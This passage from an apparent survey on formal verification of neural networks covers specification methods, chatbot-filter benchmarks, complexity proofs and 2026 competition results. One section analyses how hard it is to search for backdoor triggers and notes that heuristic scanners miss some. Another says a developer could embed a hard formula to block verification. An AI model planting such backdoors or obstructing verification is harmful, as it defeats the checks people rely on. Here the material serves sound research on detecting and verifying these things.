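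Xie and colleagues had to modify the verifier Marabou to accept several networks at once, but a VNN-LIB 2.0 file can now include a concept network.

### Activation patterns as specifications

Geng and colleagues define the input set by which neurons are on or off inside the network under test. For each digit, they run its training images through the network and record how often each neuron is on. A neuron enters the digit's pattern as "on" if it is on for at least a share δ of the images, and as "off" if it is off for at least that share. All other neurons can be in either state. The input set then contains every possible image that puts the listed neurons into the listed states. Fixing these states also shortens the search, because the verifier never has to split on a listed neuron.

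For a network with layers of 256 neurons and δ = 0.99, Marabou proved that every image fitting the pattern for the digit 1 receives the label 1. The pattern fits 959 of the 1,135 test images of that digit, or 84 percent. Boxes around the training images covered none of the test images.

The choice of δ is a trade-off. With δ = 1, the pattern lists fewer neurons and 1,124 of the test images fit it, but so do eight images of other digits. With this pattern, Marabou found counterexamples even when it searched only within 0.2 of one image. Geng and colleagues also proved that no image fits the patterns of two different digits when δ = 0.99, but with δ = 1 they could construct such an image for any pair of digits.

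Patterns can also be combined with boxes. From CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, Geng and colleagues took seven images with known adversarial examples nearby. Using patterns with δ = 0.9 within boxes ten times as wide as the original ones, they ruled out one particular wrong label for three of the seven.

This approach is weak because the pattern describes the network's reaction to an image rather than the image itself. The proof links some of the network's neurons to its output. If an image of a 7 triggered the pattern for 1, the certificate would guarantee that the network wrongly labels it 1. The link between the pattern and actual digits rests on a test result, the count of 959 out of 1,135. The certificate adds little for a single image, because running the network reveals the label anyway. It is more useful as a description of a large region in which the label cannot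 change.

Geng and colleagues wrote their patterns directly into Marabou's constraints. VNN-LIB 2.0 can now express such patterns too.

### Questions to a chatbot

Text has no equivalent of a slightly changed pixel, because there is no sentence halfway between two others. The usual solution is an embedding, a function that turns each sentence into a list of numbers, ideally so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) uses embeddings to build specifications, and its method produced the competition benchmark safeNLP.

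The benchmark covers two classification tasks. The first is to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, since recent laws require chatbots to disclose that they are. The second is to recognise medical questions, so that the system can avoid giving harmful advice. In both cases the classifier acts as a filter in front of a larger system, and certifying the filter does not certify what a language model behind it writes.

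To build an input set, Casadio and colleagues start from one sentence, such as "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?", and generate variations. Some contain typing errors, some drop or repeat a word or change a verb, and a language model rephrases others completely. The existing model Sentence-BERT helps turn each variation into a point in a 30-dimensional space. The input set is the smallest box around these points, after a rotation that makes the boxes tighter. The specification requires the classifier to give every point in the box the label of the original sentence.

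The classifier has 30 inputs, 128 hidden ReLU neurons and two outputs. The competition runs 1,080 queries with a limit of 20 seconds each. In 2026, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck both settled all of them, proving 418 and finding counterexamples for 662. Branching was needed for many of the proofs. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that uses a gradient attack and bound propagation without branching, found all 662 counterexamples but proved only 161 of the 418.

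The classifiers failed 61 percent of the queries, although their designers had trained them to be robust in these boxes. But each counterexample is a list of 30 numbers, and nobody can turn it back into a sentence because embeddings have no inverse. A sentence and its six variations give seven points, while a box in 30 dimensions has about a billion corners. Most of the box is far from any of the seven points, and possibly from the embedding of any sentence. The 662 counterexamples therefore do not show that the classifiers would misclassify any actual question.

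The proofs have the opposite problem, since a box that contains no new sentences is easy to certify and useless. Casadio and colleagues measured this by generating new variations and counting how many fell inside the boxes:

| Shape around each sentence | Robot questions: new variations inside | Robot questions: shapes proved | Medical questions: new variations inside | Medical questions: shapes proved |
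|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube reaching 0.005 in each direction | 1.95% | 98.2% | 0.09% | 99.6% |
| Cube reaching 0.05 in each direction | 38.5% | 18.5% | 28.5% | 62.6% |
| Box around variations of the sentence | 47.7% | 45.1% | 28.7% | 88.4% |

The columns for shapes proved give the best result among the trained classifiers. The tiny cubes score very well on this measure, but those around medical questions contained only 10 of 11,209 new variations. The boxes built from variations contain a much larger share. For robot questions, they hold nearly half of the new variations while filling less than one part in 10²² of the region that the training sentences span.

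The training method made a large difference. For robot questions, a classifier with ordinary training passed 11.7 percent of the boxes. Training on the worst points in such boxes raised this to 45.1 percent. Adding variations to the training data left it between 11 and 14 percent.

The coverage figures look better than they are for two reasons. First, they include boxes that the verifier could not prove, so certificates cover less than 47.7 percent of new robot questions, or roughly a fifth if the proved boxes contain a proportional share of those questions. Second, the new variations come from the same original sentences and the same kinds of program as the boxes, and a real user may phrase the question in a way that none of these programs would produce.

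A box may also contain sentences with a different meaning. Casadio and colleagues asked the language model Vicuna to rephrase a message in which a user says they like chatting to humans and asks whether the chatbot is one. One of its answers was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is no longer a question about being human. If this sentence's embedding lies in a certified box, the classifier will provably misclassify it.

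Casadio and colleagues propose several safeguards. Their method can shrink a box until it excludes every known sentence of the other class. People can check samples of the variations, and developers can report how often sentences with the wrong meaning fall inside certified boxes. These measures catch errors in sentences that someone has tried.

### Between the map and the world

Every semantic input set has some version of this gap, because a proof about N(g(p)) covers only the inputs that g produces. If g produces cases that cannot occur, like the impossible people in fairness queries, a proof is harder to find but still correct. If g misses real cases, the certificate does not apply to them. If g produces something that no longer has the intended meaning, the specification itself is wrong.

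One defence of imperfect generators is that they make the certificate more relevant to actual use than boxes of pixels do, since the boxes miss nearly all the changes that matter there. This is convincing for simple formulas. A shear formula describes sheared digits well, and anyone can read it and see what it leaves out. A learned generator needs measurements to justify the same trust.

Developers can take new photographs and, for each one, search for the parameters p that bring g(p) closest to it. Some difference will remain, since a generator with five inputs cannot reproduce every detail of a real scene. If no pixel differs by more than r, the developers can enlarge the input set to include every image within r of some g(p). The set then covers these photographs, but every pixel can again vary independently, so the query loses much of the advantage that g was supposed to bring. The enlarged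 set may also contain adversarial examples, like the one at a distance of 0.2 in the MNIST example.

Suppose the proof succeeds anyway, and 1,000 new photographs all fall inside the enlarged set. Then, with 95 percent confidence, the network's error rate on photographs from the same source is below 0.3 percent. But a developer could draw the same conclusion without a verifier by running the network on the same 1,000 photographs and finding no errors.

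The proof adds information about inputs that do not come from that source in the usual proportions. For example, an attacker may choose the worst angle and lighting that g can express, or an aircraft may have an offset and heading that appear together in none of the 1,000 photographs. If g represents such cases faithfully, the certificate covers them however rare they are. But the photographs provide little evidence that g is faithful there, because they contain few or no such cases.

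## How hard the problem is in theory

A complete verifier reaches an answer given enough time, which could be seconds or billions of years. Complexity theory studies how the work a problem requires grows with its size, which here is roughly the number of digits needed to write down the network and the specification.

Theorists count a method as fast if its running time is at most a fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. They call this polynomial time, and P is the class of yes-or-no questions that some polynomial-time method answers. Exponential running times grow much faster. For n = 100, n³ is a million, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

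NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. One example is whether a large Sudoku grid has a solution, because a completed grid proves that it does. Co-NP contains the questions for which every "no" has such a proof. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for everything in NP, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. Co-NP-complete is defined the same way, with co-NP in place of NP.

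For ReLU networks with linear conditions on the inputs and outputs, deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. Deciding whether the specification holds is the same problem with the "yes" and "no" answers swapped, so it is co-NP-complete.

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a proof that none exists has to cover every input. If NP and co-NP are different, as most theorists believe, then some true specifications have no short checkable proof in any format, however much verifiers improve.

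### A formula written as a network

The usual way to prove that a problem is NP-hard is a reduction, which translates every instance of a known NP-hard problem into an instance of the new one. For verification, the known problem is 3-SAT. It asks whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies a formula such as

(a or b or not c) and (not a or b or c).

Each bracket is a clause, and each variable or negated variable in it is a literal. A clause is true if at least one of its literals is true, and the formula is true if all its clauses are true.

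Wurm gives a translation into ReLU networks that is easy to follow by hand. In a slightly simplified form, the network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. It computes:

- for the literal "a", the value 2·ReLU(a − ½), and for "not a", the value 2·ReLU(½ − a)
- for each clause, the sum s of its three literal values, capped at 1 by computing ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1)
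- as output, the sum of the clause values

The table follows three inputs (a, b, c) through the network for the formula above:

| | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1) | (0.7, 0.5, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literals a, b, not c | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.4, 0, 0 |
| First clause | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Literals not a, b, c | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0.2 |
| Second clause | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0.6 |

On inputs of 0 and 1, the output is the number of true clauses. The assignment (1, 0, 0) satisfies one clause and (1, 0, 1) satisfies both. If the specification is "the output is at most 1.5 for every input in the cube", then (1, 0, 1) is both a counterexample and a solution of the formula.

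A verifier also searches fractional inputs, so the translation works only if no fractional input can reach a high output when there is no real solution. Rounding turns any input into an assignment by replacing values above ½ with 1 and the rest with 0. If a clause is false after rounding, each of its literals already had the value 0 before rounding, because 2·ReLU(a − ½) is 0 whenever a ≤ ½ and 2·ReLU(½ − a) is 0 whenever a > ½. That clause therefore contributed nothing to the original output, and every other clause contributed at most 1. So the original output is at most the number of clauses that are true after rounding, and no fractional input gives a higher output than the assignment it rounds to.

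The same argument works for any formula with m clauses. The specification "the output is at most m − ½" holds exactly when the formula has no solution. Wurm's full version, which allows inputs of any size, turns a formula with n variables and m clauses into a network with 4n + 2m + 1 neurons. A polynomial-time verifier for all ReLU networks would therefore solve 3-SAT, and every other problem in NP, in polynomial time.

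### Repairs to the first proof

Katz and colleagues, who built the verifier Reluplex, stated in 2017 that the problem is NP-complete. They were right, but Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found errors in both halves of their proof.

Katz and colleagues argued that the problem belongs to NP by using the counterexample itself as the short proof. But inputs are real numbers, and their argument did not rule out a network whose only counterexamples need an enormous number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use the activation pattern as the proof, which takes one bit per neuron. Once the pattern is fixed, finding a counterexample that fits it is a linear program, solvable in polynomial time. A standard theorem about linear programs then shows that if any counterexample exists, there is one of manageable length.

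The hardness half was also a reduction from 3-SAT, but it relied on a small subnetwork to force every input close to 0 or 1. For an input x and a small number ε, the subnetwork computes

z = ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1),

and Katz and colleagues claimed that z lies between 0 and ε only if x is within ε of 0 or 1. With ε = 0.1 and x = 0.5, however, z is 0, so the subnetwork accepts an input halfway between true and false. In fact it accepts everything from 0 to 1. Sälzer and Lange replace it with ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. Katz and colleagues had repaired this half in a different way in a longer version of their article, but according to Sälzer and Lange that version still has the gap about digits.

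### Hardness in very simple networks

Sälzer and Lange showed that verification is hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. They turn a Boolean formula into a network with n inputs, each between 0 and 1. The network adds up |x − ½| over its inputs and subtracts a penalty for every clause of the formula that the inputs leave unsatisfied. The output reaches n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every penalty is zero, so deciding whether it can equal n/2 amounts to deciding whether the formula can be satisfied. Sälzer and Lange also proved that deeper networks stay hard to verify when every weight and offset is either zero, one fixed negative number or one fixed positive number.

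These proofs use a box in which every input runs from 0 to 1, or no limits on the inputs at all. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, showed that the choice of input set makes no difference as long as it contains a small ball. They start from a graph whose edges carry positive and negative weights. The question is whether someone can split the nodes into two groups so that the edges between the groups have a positive total weight, which is NP-complete. The network has one input xᵢ for each node and computes

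the sum over all edges of wᵢⱼ·|xᵢ − xⱼ|,

where each absolute value takes two ReLU neurons. If the inputs are 0 for one group and 1 for the other, the output is exactly the weight between the groups. This network has no offsets, so halving the input halves the output. If the output is positive anywhere, it is therefore also positive at points as close to zero as anyone likes, and suitable offsets move the whole construction to any other place.

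Shrinking ε makes most local robustness queries easier in practice, but for every ε, however small, some networks with a single hidden layer remain hard to verify.

### How the property changes the difficulty

The hardness of a property depends largely on how its definition combines "for all" and "there exists". Wurm shows this by writing the whole network as a formula that contains only additions, comparisons and multiplications by known constants. A 1985 theorem by Eduardo Sontag then sets an upper limit on the difficulty of any property of the network, based on how often its definition switches between the two phrases. Problems with no switch belong to NP or co-NP, and each switch raises the limit by one level in the polynomial hierarchy of complexity classes.

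For ReLU networks, the results that Wurm proves or collects include:

| Question | Form | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Does any allowed input lead to a given set of outputs? | there exists x | NP-complete |
| Does the output always stay within fixed limits? | for all x | co-NP-complete |
| Do two networks compute the same function? | for all x | co-NP-complete |
| Is the network monotone, fair or free of interference? | for all x and x′ | co-NP-complete |
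| Do all inputs that lead to a given set of outputs lie close together? | for all x and x′ | co-NP-complete |
| Does a backdoor trigger from a finite alphabet exist? | there exists a trigger such that for all x | complete for the second level |
| Does every input have a close neighbour with a different label? | for all x there exists x′ | at most the second level |
| Can small errors in the weights cause a bad output? | there exist weights and x | complete for a class not known to lie in the hierarchy |

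"Fair" here means attribute-only fairness. Non-interference is an old requirement from computer security that the output depend only on public inputs, not on secret ones.

The hardness proof for monotonicity needs only a small addition to the formula network. Let M be the output of that network for a formula with m clauses, and let g = ReLU(M − (m − 1)). Then g is zero everywhere if the formula has no solution, and reaches 1 somewhere if it has one. Now add an input t between 0 and 1 and compute ReLU(g − t). This new output is always zero if g is, but where g reaches 1, it falls from 1 to 0 as t rises. So the new network is monotonically non-decreasing in t exactly when the formula has no solution.

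These properties can take longer to check in practice than simple output limits, even though both belong to the same complexity class. Checking them involves a second copy of the network, and the complexity class doesn't reflect the extra time this takes.

Wurm points out that exact non-interference is also too strict for most trained networks. If the secret correlates with anything in the training data, the output will almost certainly depend on it a little. Wurm's proposed replacement compares two groups of people and requires that for every output in one group there exists a similar output in the other, which moves the problem up to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Often it is enough to require that changing only the secret inputs moves the output by at most δ. This simpler relaxation is still a "for all" statement about two copies of the network, so it stays in co-NP.

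Some useful promises need both "for every" and "there exists", such as a bank's promise that every rejected applicant could change something and get the loan. For a fixed network and linear limits on the changes, checking this promise is a problem at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy or below. Group fairness does not fit at any level of the hierarchy, because it concerns proportions. Wurm expects such counting questions to be harder still but leaves them open.

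### Searching for a backdoor trigger

A backdoored network behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a small sticker in the corner of a photograph, and then gives whatever label the attacker chose. Wurm turns this into a decision problem. Given a region of the image, a finite list of permitted pixel values and a target label j, the question is:

Is there a pattern τ such that, for every image x, the network gives the label j once τ replaces that region of x?

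A verifier can check any one pattern, since a claim about every image containing that pattern is an ordinary specification with some pixels fixed. The difficulty is the number of patterns. A patch of three by three pixels that are each black or white has 512 possible patterns, and checking each in turn may be practical. With 256 shades of grey, the same patch has about 5 × 10²¹ possible patterns.

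Wurm proves that the problem is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Unless the hierarchy collapses, which most theorists consider unlikely, no scanner that makes only polynomially many calls to a verifier can decide every case, even if the verifier answers instantly. Practical scanners such as Neural Cleanse use heuristics to search for likely triggers and can miss some.

The proof requires pixel values to come from a finite list. In the formula network, an input of exactly ½ gives both "a" and "not a" the value 0, so an attacker who can use any real number does not have to choose between them. Wurm gives a one-variable formula for which this produces a trigger even though no trigger made of zeros and ones exists, so searching over real values can give a different answer from searching over zeros and ones. Whether the search over real-valued triggers is equally hard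 remains open. Wurm suggests that the same effect may explain why scanners that search over continuous values sometimes report triggers that nobody planted, but a single artificial example is weak evidence for this.

Wurm's definition is also stricter than the usual idea of a backdoor, because a trigger must work on every permitted image. Under this definition, a network that gives every image the label j automatically has a trigger. The result concerns the worst case over all networks, so it does not establish how hard it is to find a typical planted trigger. Separate work on cryptographically hidden backdoors addresses networks that an attacker has built to resist inspection.

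### When the weights are uncertain

So far the weights have been known exactly, but in a real device they may not be. Radiation or an attacker can flip bits in memory, and analog chips store each weight only approximately. An engineer may therefore want to know whether any combination of small errors in the weights can cause an unsafe output.

This changes the mathematics because a weight multiplies the value that passes through it. If a signal x passes through two neurons that only multiply it by their weights, w₁ and w₂, the output is w₂·w₁·x. This is linear in x when the weights are known, but when they are also unknown it is a product of three unknowns, and a chain of d layers gives a product of d + 1 unknowns. The mixed-integer encoding from the first section requires every constraint to be linear, so it no longer works.

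Wurm proves that the problem is complete for the class ∃ℝ, which means it is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. This class contains NP, but nobody has shown that it lies within the polynomial hierarchy. The result holds even for networks without ReLUs, in which every neuron only adds up its inputs. When the weights are known, such a network is a linear function, and the usual verification questions about it are in P. The problem stays just as hard when the tolerances shrink as the network grows.

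Verifiers can still prove some networks safe against such errors, for example by using interval arithmetic for the weights as well as the inputs. But Wurm shows that no mixed-integer encoding of polynomial size can determine in general whether a network is safe unless ∃ℝ equals NP.

The proof assumes that a single stored weight appears in two places in the network. Convolutional networks, the usual design for images, reuse weights this way, so the assumption is realistic for them. The difficulty is unknown if every weight appears only once or if only one weight is faulty.

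### Curved functions

Verification may be undecidable for networks with curved activation functions such as the sigmoid or tanh, meaning that no algorithm could answer every instance correctly, however long it ran. It is decidable for ReLU networks, because a verifier can check all the activation patterns one by one.

In the middle of the twentieth century, the logician Alfred Tarski found an algorithm that decides every statement about real numbers built from addition, multiplication and comparison. Tarski's exponential function problem is whether such an algorithm still exists when the statements can also include the exponential function. The activation functions sigmoid and tanh are built from exponentials. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) proved that exact verification of networks with these functions is decidable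 if and only if Tarski's problem has a positive answer. The problem was still open when the paper was written.

The difficulty arises only in borderline cases. Over a bounded box of inputs, repeated splitting eventually proves any claim that holds with some margin, and an ever finer search eventually finds a counterexample to any false claim. The verifier can run forever only when a claim holds with no margin, such as a limit of 1 on an output whose maximum is exactly 1. Users can avoid this by accepting a small error ε in the answer. Isac and colleagues cite a result that the problem is then NP-complete, as it is for ReLU networks.

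### Rounded arithmetic

Computers store each value in a fixed number of bits and round after every operation, rather than calculating with exact real numbers. The number of possible inputs is therefore finite, so every question about a fixed-size network is decidable, if only by trying every input, though not necessarily easy to answer.

*The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) proved that deciding whether a counterexample exists remains NP-complete for ReLU networks with rounded arithmetic. The reduction that shows hardness for exact arithmetic still works with rounding because it uses only numbers such as 0, ½ and 1, which every reasonable format stores exactly.

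In a 2021 paper, Henzinger and colleagues proved that one version of the problem is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and it includes the whole polynomial hierarchy. Alsmann and colleagues show that rounding alone does not cause this higher difficulty, although the 2021 result is often read that way. The difficulty appears only if the specification also refers to individual bits of the inputs and outputs and the number format is part of the question.

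The number format matters because a short description can specify very long numbers. The number 1,000,000 has only seven digits, but a format with that many bits makes each input a million bits long, so a counterexample may be exponentially longer than the problem description. In a network already stored in a particular format, each weight takes up the format's full number of bits, and the problem is NP-complete even with bit-level specifications. A developer who verifies an 8-bit or 32-bit network therefore faces the same class of problem as before.

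### Inputs of any length

Language models add another complication because a text can have any length. They use transformers, in which a mechanism called attention sets how much each part of the text influences the others. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) studies whether a given transformer encoder accepts any text at all, which is about the simplest question for a verifier. The problem is undecidable for encoders that use a sufficiently expressive form of attention in which only the highest-scoring parts count. It remains undecidable if the number of bits per value may grow with the logarithm of the text's length. Bollig covers a similar result for recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time.

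The problem becomes decidable when the length of the text is limited. It is also decidable for encoders with a fixed number of bits per value if the signals that mark each word's position repeat at regular intervals. For this second case, *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* gives an upper bound of NEXPTIME, the exponential counterpart of NP, in which the proof of a "yes" answer may be exponentially long.

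Every deployed language model has a maximum text length and a fixed number format, so undecidability does not apply to it directly. Checking every possible text is still impractical, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible 1,000-token texts has about 4,700 digits. The undecidability results do rule out a general method that could settle such questions for every encoder in these classes and for texts of every length.

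### Does hard mean hopeless?

These results leave open whether verification can work for networks of useful size. If P and NP differ, NP-hardness means that no method is fast on every instance, but a method could still be fast on nearly all the instances that matter in practice.

The number of variables in a 3-SAT formula is not enough to tell how hard it is to solve. Engineers who check chip designs routinely use SAT solvers on formulas with more than a million variables, and the solvers succeed because those formulas contain a lot of structure they can exploit. Yet the same solvers fail to solve some formulas with only a few hundred variables.

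The hard networks in the proofs are also unlike trained ones. Their weights encode a logical puzzle, and nothing in ordinary training favours such weights. Each of the trained ACAS Xu networks, for instance, has up to 2³⁰⁰ activation patterns, yet current tools handle them easily.

Sälzer and Lange show that the verification problem is solvable in polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons has a fixed limit. The same is true if the limit applies only to unstable neurons. With 20 unstable neurons, a verifier needs to solve at most about a million linear programs, however many stable neurons the network has.

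Verification is also easier when the effective input dimension is small. If a network has two inputs and one hidden layer of 100 neurons, each neuron switches on or off along a straight line in the input plane, and 100 lines divide the plane into at most 5,051 regions, so at most that many of the 2¹⁰⁰ on/off patterns can occur. Froese and colleagues found an algorithm for a related question, whether a ReLU layer ever gives two different input points the same output. The exponential part of its running time is (d + 1)ᵈ, which depends only on the input dimension d and is 7,776 when d = 5.

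Developers can also train networks to be easy to verify, for example with SMiLE or by rewarding tight bounds or stable neurons during training. This does not contradict the hardness results, because those cover all networks, while these methods produce networks from a much smaller set that is easier to verify.

A more ambitious hope was that networks that are hard to verify are rare exceptions. The simplex method for linear programs offers a precedent. Some linear programs make it take exponentially many steps, but in 2004 Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng proved that adding a little random noise to the numbers makes its expected running time polynomial. Their approach, called smoothed analysis, lets an adversary choose the worst instance and then averages the running time over the noise. If the same were true of verification, hard networks would depend on precise coincidences among their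 weights, and training would be very unlikely to produce one.

Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, proved that adding small random noise to a network's parameters does not, in general, make exact verification easy. In the theorem, an adversary picks a network with one hidden layer and weights between −1 and 1, and random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 then changes every weight and offset independently. If a complete verifier had polynomial expected running time on all such networks, then randomised algorithms could solve every problem in NP in polynomial time with only a small chance of error. Most theorists consider that about as unlikely as P = NP.

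The proof has to produce hard networks for which noise in the weights doesn't change the verification result. In the formula network above, a formula that fails by a single clause differs only slightly from one with a solution, and noise in thousands of weights could easily hide the difference. Soltanalian therefore starts from a stronger theorem by Johan Håstad, which states that it is NP-hard even to distinguish formulas that have a solution from formulas in which no assignment satisfies more than 90 percent of the clauses.

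For a formula with 6,000 clauses, Soltanalian's network scores a third of a point for each satisfied clause, so its maximum output is 2,000 if the formula has a solution and at most 1,800 if at least a tenth of the clauses always fail. With a limit of 1,900 on the output, noise that moves the output by less than 100 cannot change the verdict. Soltanalian's bound on the total effect of the noise is about 52 on average and is rarely far from that. For larger formulas, the gap and the effect of the noise both grow in proportion to the number of clauses, so the noise remains too small to change the verdict.

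The theorem removes one reason for optimism but not the others. The adversary still starts from a network built around a logical puzzle, and adding noise to its weights does not turn it into a network trained on data. Soltanalian states that the result does not predict running times for trained networks, and that fast methods remain possible when there are few inputs, few unstable neurons or favourable training. No theorem shows whether the networks that training typically produces are hard or easy to verify, so their difficulty has to be measured.

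A developer who wanted to prevent verification could use the reduction to build a hard formula into part of a network. Noise of the size in Soltanalian's theorem would not reliably make the network easy to verify. The worst case is therefore more relevant for networks from an untrusted source than for networks that a developer has trained in good faith.

All these hardness results also depend on the assumption that P and NP differ, which is still unproved as of December 2026. If P equals NP, the polynomial hierarchy collapses into P, so polynomial-time methods exist for both ordinary verification and the search for triggers, though they might still be too slow to use. If P and NP differ, no complete verifier can run in polynomial time on every ReLU network.

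## How large the verified networks are

In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties in a benchmark on VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters (weights and offsets). It did not resolve 77 of 200 queries on two other image classifiers with only about 70,000 parameters each. The number of parameters alone is therefore a poor predictor of whether a verifier will succeed.

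### What makes a network hard to verify

The number of unstable neurons matters more, and it depends on the input set as well as the network. In the network from the first section, f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), the inputs to the two neurons are 0.1 and 0.3 at the point (0.4, 0.7). If x₁ and x₂ can each change by up to ε = 0.04, both neurons stay on, so f is linear over the whole box and one short calculation settles any query. At ε = 0.1 the first neuron is unstable, and at ε = 0.2 both are. The number of activation patterns to consider rises from one to four, although the network is the same.

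A network can also be made harder to verify without changing its outputs. At ε = 0.04, the second neuron's input z₂ stays between 0.22 and 0.38, so ReLU(z₂) equals z₂. Replacing this neuron with 0.3 + ReLU(z₂ − 0.3) − ReLU(0.3 − z₂) does not change the output for any input in the box, but it replaces a stable neuron with two unstable ones. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark, Relusplitter, that uses this kind of replacement to make existing problems harder. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 120 of its queries, while PyRAT settled 94.

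The number of inputs that can vary (the effective input dimension) matters as well:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Free inputs | Settled by α,β-CROWN in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
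| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| cGAN | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| VGG16 | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

The lattice networks and the cGAN networks are large, but their queries have only two and five free inputs, respectively. Many of the lattice networks' weights are zero, because each one combines several separate computations into a single network so that ordinary tools can read it.

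VGG16 takes images with 150,528 colour values, but its simplest queries change only a single pixel. The first layer has about 3.2 million neurons, each connected to a patch of three by three pixels, so one pixel can affect at most 576 of them. The affected area widens in later layers, but for these queries the verifier still has far less to bound than the parameter count suggests. The hardest queries in the benchmark let every colour value vary. Ladner and colleagues do not state by how much, so it is unclear how strong those guarantees are.

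Having many free inputs matters much less when the property is false, because one counterexample settles the query. Another benchmark, from Collins Aerospace, has 1.2 million free inputs, the most in the competition. Four tools settled all six of its queries by finding counterexamples.

Very small networks can also be hard to verify. The SAT ReLU benchmark encodes random logical formulas as networks, much as reductions in complexity theory do, and these networks have 100 to 35,000 parameters. α,β-CROWN settled all 100 queries, but PyRAT proved only 39 of the 50 true properties and NNV proved none. PyRAT and NNV each proved 45 properties of the Collins networks for aircraft components, which have up to 262,000 parameters.

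### The results of 2026

The regular track, the main part of the 2026 competition, had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 queries. Each benchmark had a total time limit, usually six hours or less, so most queries had a limit between 20 seconds and 20 minutes. The leading tools ran on a rented machine with one graphics processor with 24 GB of memory.

| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Total settled | Share of 3,373 |
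|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 | 94% |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 | 92% |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 | 79% |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 | 78% |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 | 46% |

α,β-CROWN also settled all 245 queries in the smaller extended track. On the ACAS Xu networks, it typically needed about two seconds for a proof and a third of a second for a counterexample.

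These shares describe the competition's problems, not neural networks in general. The people who propose benchmarks choose the networks and input sets, and have good reason to avoid problems that no tool can solve. Developers can also tune their tools for each benchmark. SuperSimple settled nearly half the queries without branching, so many of the queries hardly test a complete verifier.

Of the 209 queries that α,β-CROWN left open, 190 come from five benchmarks on the local robustness of image classifiers, where thousands of pixel values vary at once. The benchmarks on VGG16, cGAN, lattice networks and computer systems all include networks with more than 30 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN left only one query open across the four.

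Vibecheck came second although it was only two months old. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, mostly using the model Claude Opus 4.8. It combines known techniques, such as bound propagation and mixed-integer programming, with a branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors that they describe as "maybe new". They also work on nnenum, an older tool that settled 1,378 queries. Comparing the two tools' totals somewhat overstates Vibecheck's advantage, because nnenum entered only about half as many benchmarks and ran without a graphics processor.

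Vibecheck's result suggests that experts with an AI assistant can now build a competitive verifier in weeks. But Vibecheck did not extend verification to harder problems. It settled at most one query that α,β-CROWN missed on each benchmark in the regular track.

### The trend since 2020

Dedicated verifiers could first handle networks of a few hundred neurons in 2017, three years before the competition began. The competition added VGG16 and the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet classifiers in 2022, and the vision transformers in 2023. Since then it has grown mainly in the variety of its networks and properties, and VGG16 is still its largest network.

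Earlier reports show how much else has changed. The figures for 2024 are from Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, and those for 2025 from Kaulen and colleagues:

| Year | Tools ranked | Regular benchmarks | Extended benchmarks | Tools using a graphics processor | First and second place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
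| 2024 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 4 | α,β-CROWN, PyRAT |
| 2025 | 7 | 16 | 9 | 4 | α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT |
| 2026 | 13 | 24 | 6 | 10 | α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck |

These changes mean that results cannot be compared cleanly across years. The regular track doubled in size in two years, so comparing the number of queries settled in 2024 with the number settled in 2026 is not very informative. Some benchmarks also changed while keeping a similar name. The CIFAR-100 benchmark, for example, now has two of the four networks it had in 2022. The organisers offered the same three types of machine in all three years, but PyRAT switched to a machine with a graphics processor between 2025 and 2026, so its results for those years reflect different hardware as well as different software.

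Comparisons on a fixed problem, such as the fall in ACAS Xu solving times since 2017, are more reliable. In 2025 the α,β-CROWN team added Clip-and-Verify, which cuts away parts of a branch that cannot contain a counterexample and uses the smaller region to tighten the bounds. According to Kaulen and colleagues, it more than halved the running time on Lyapunov functions, which certify that a controller is stable.

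### Training networks to be verifiable

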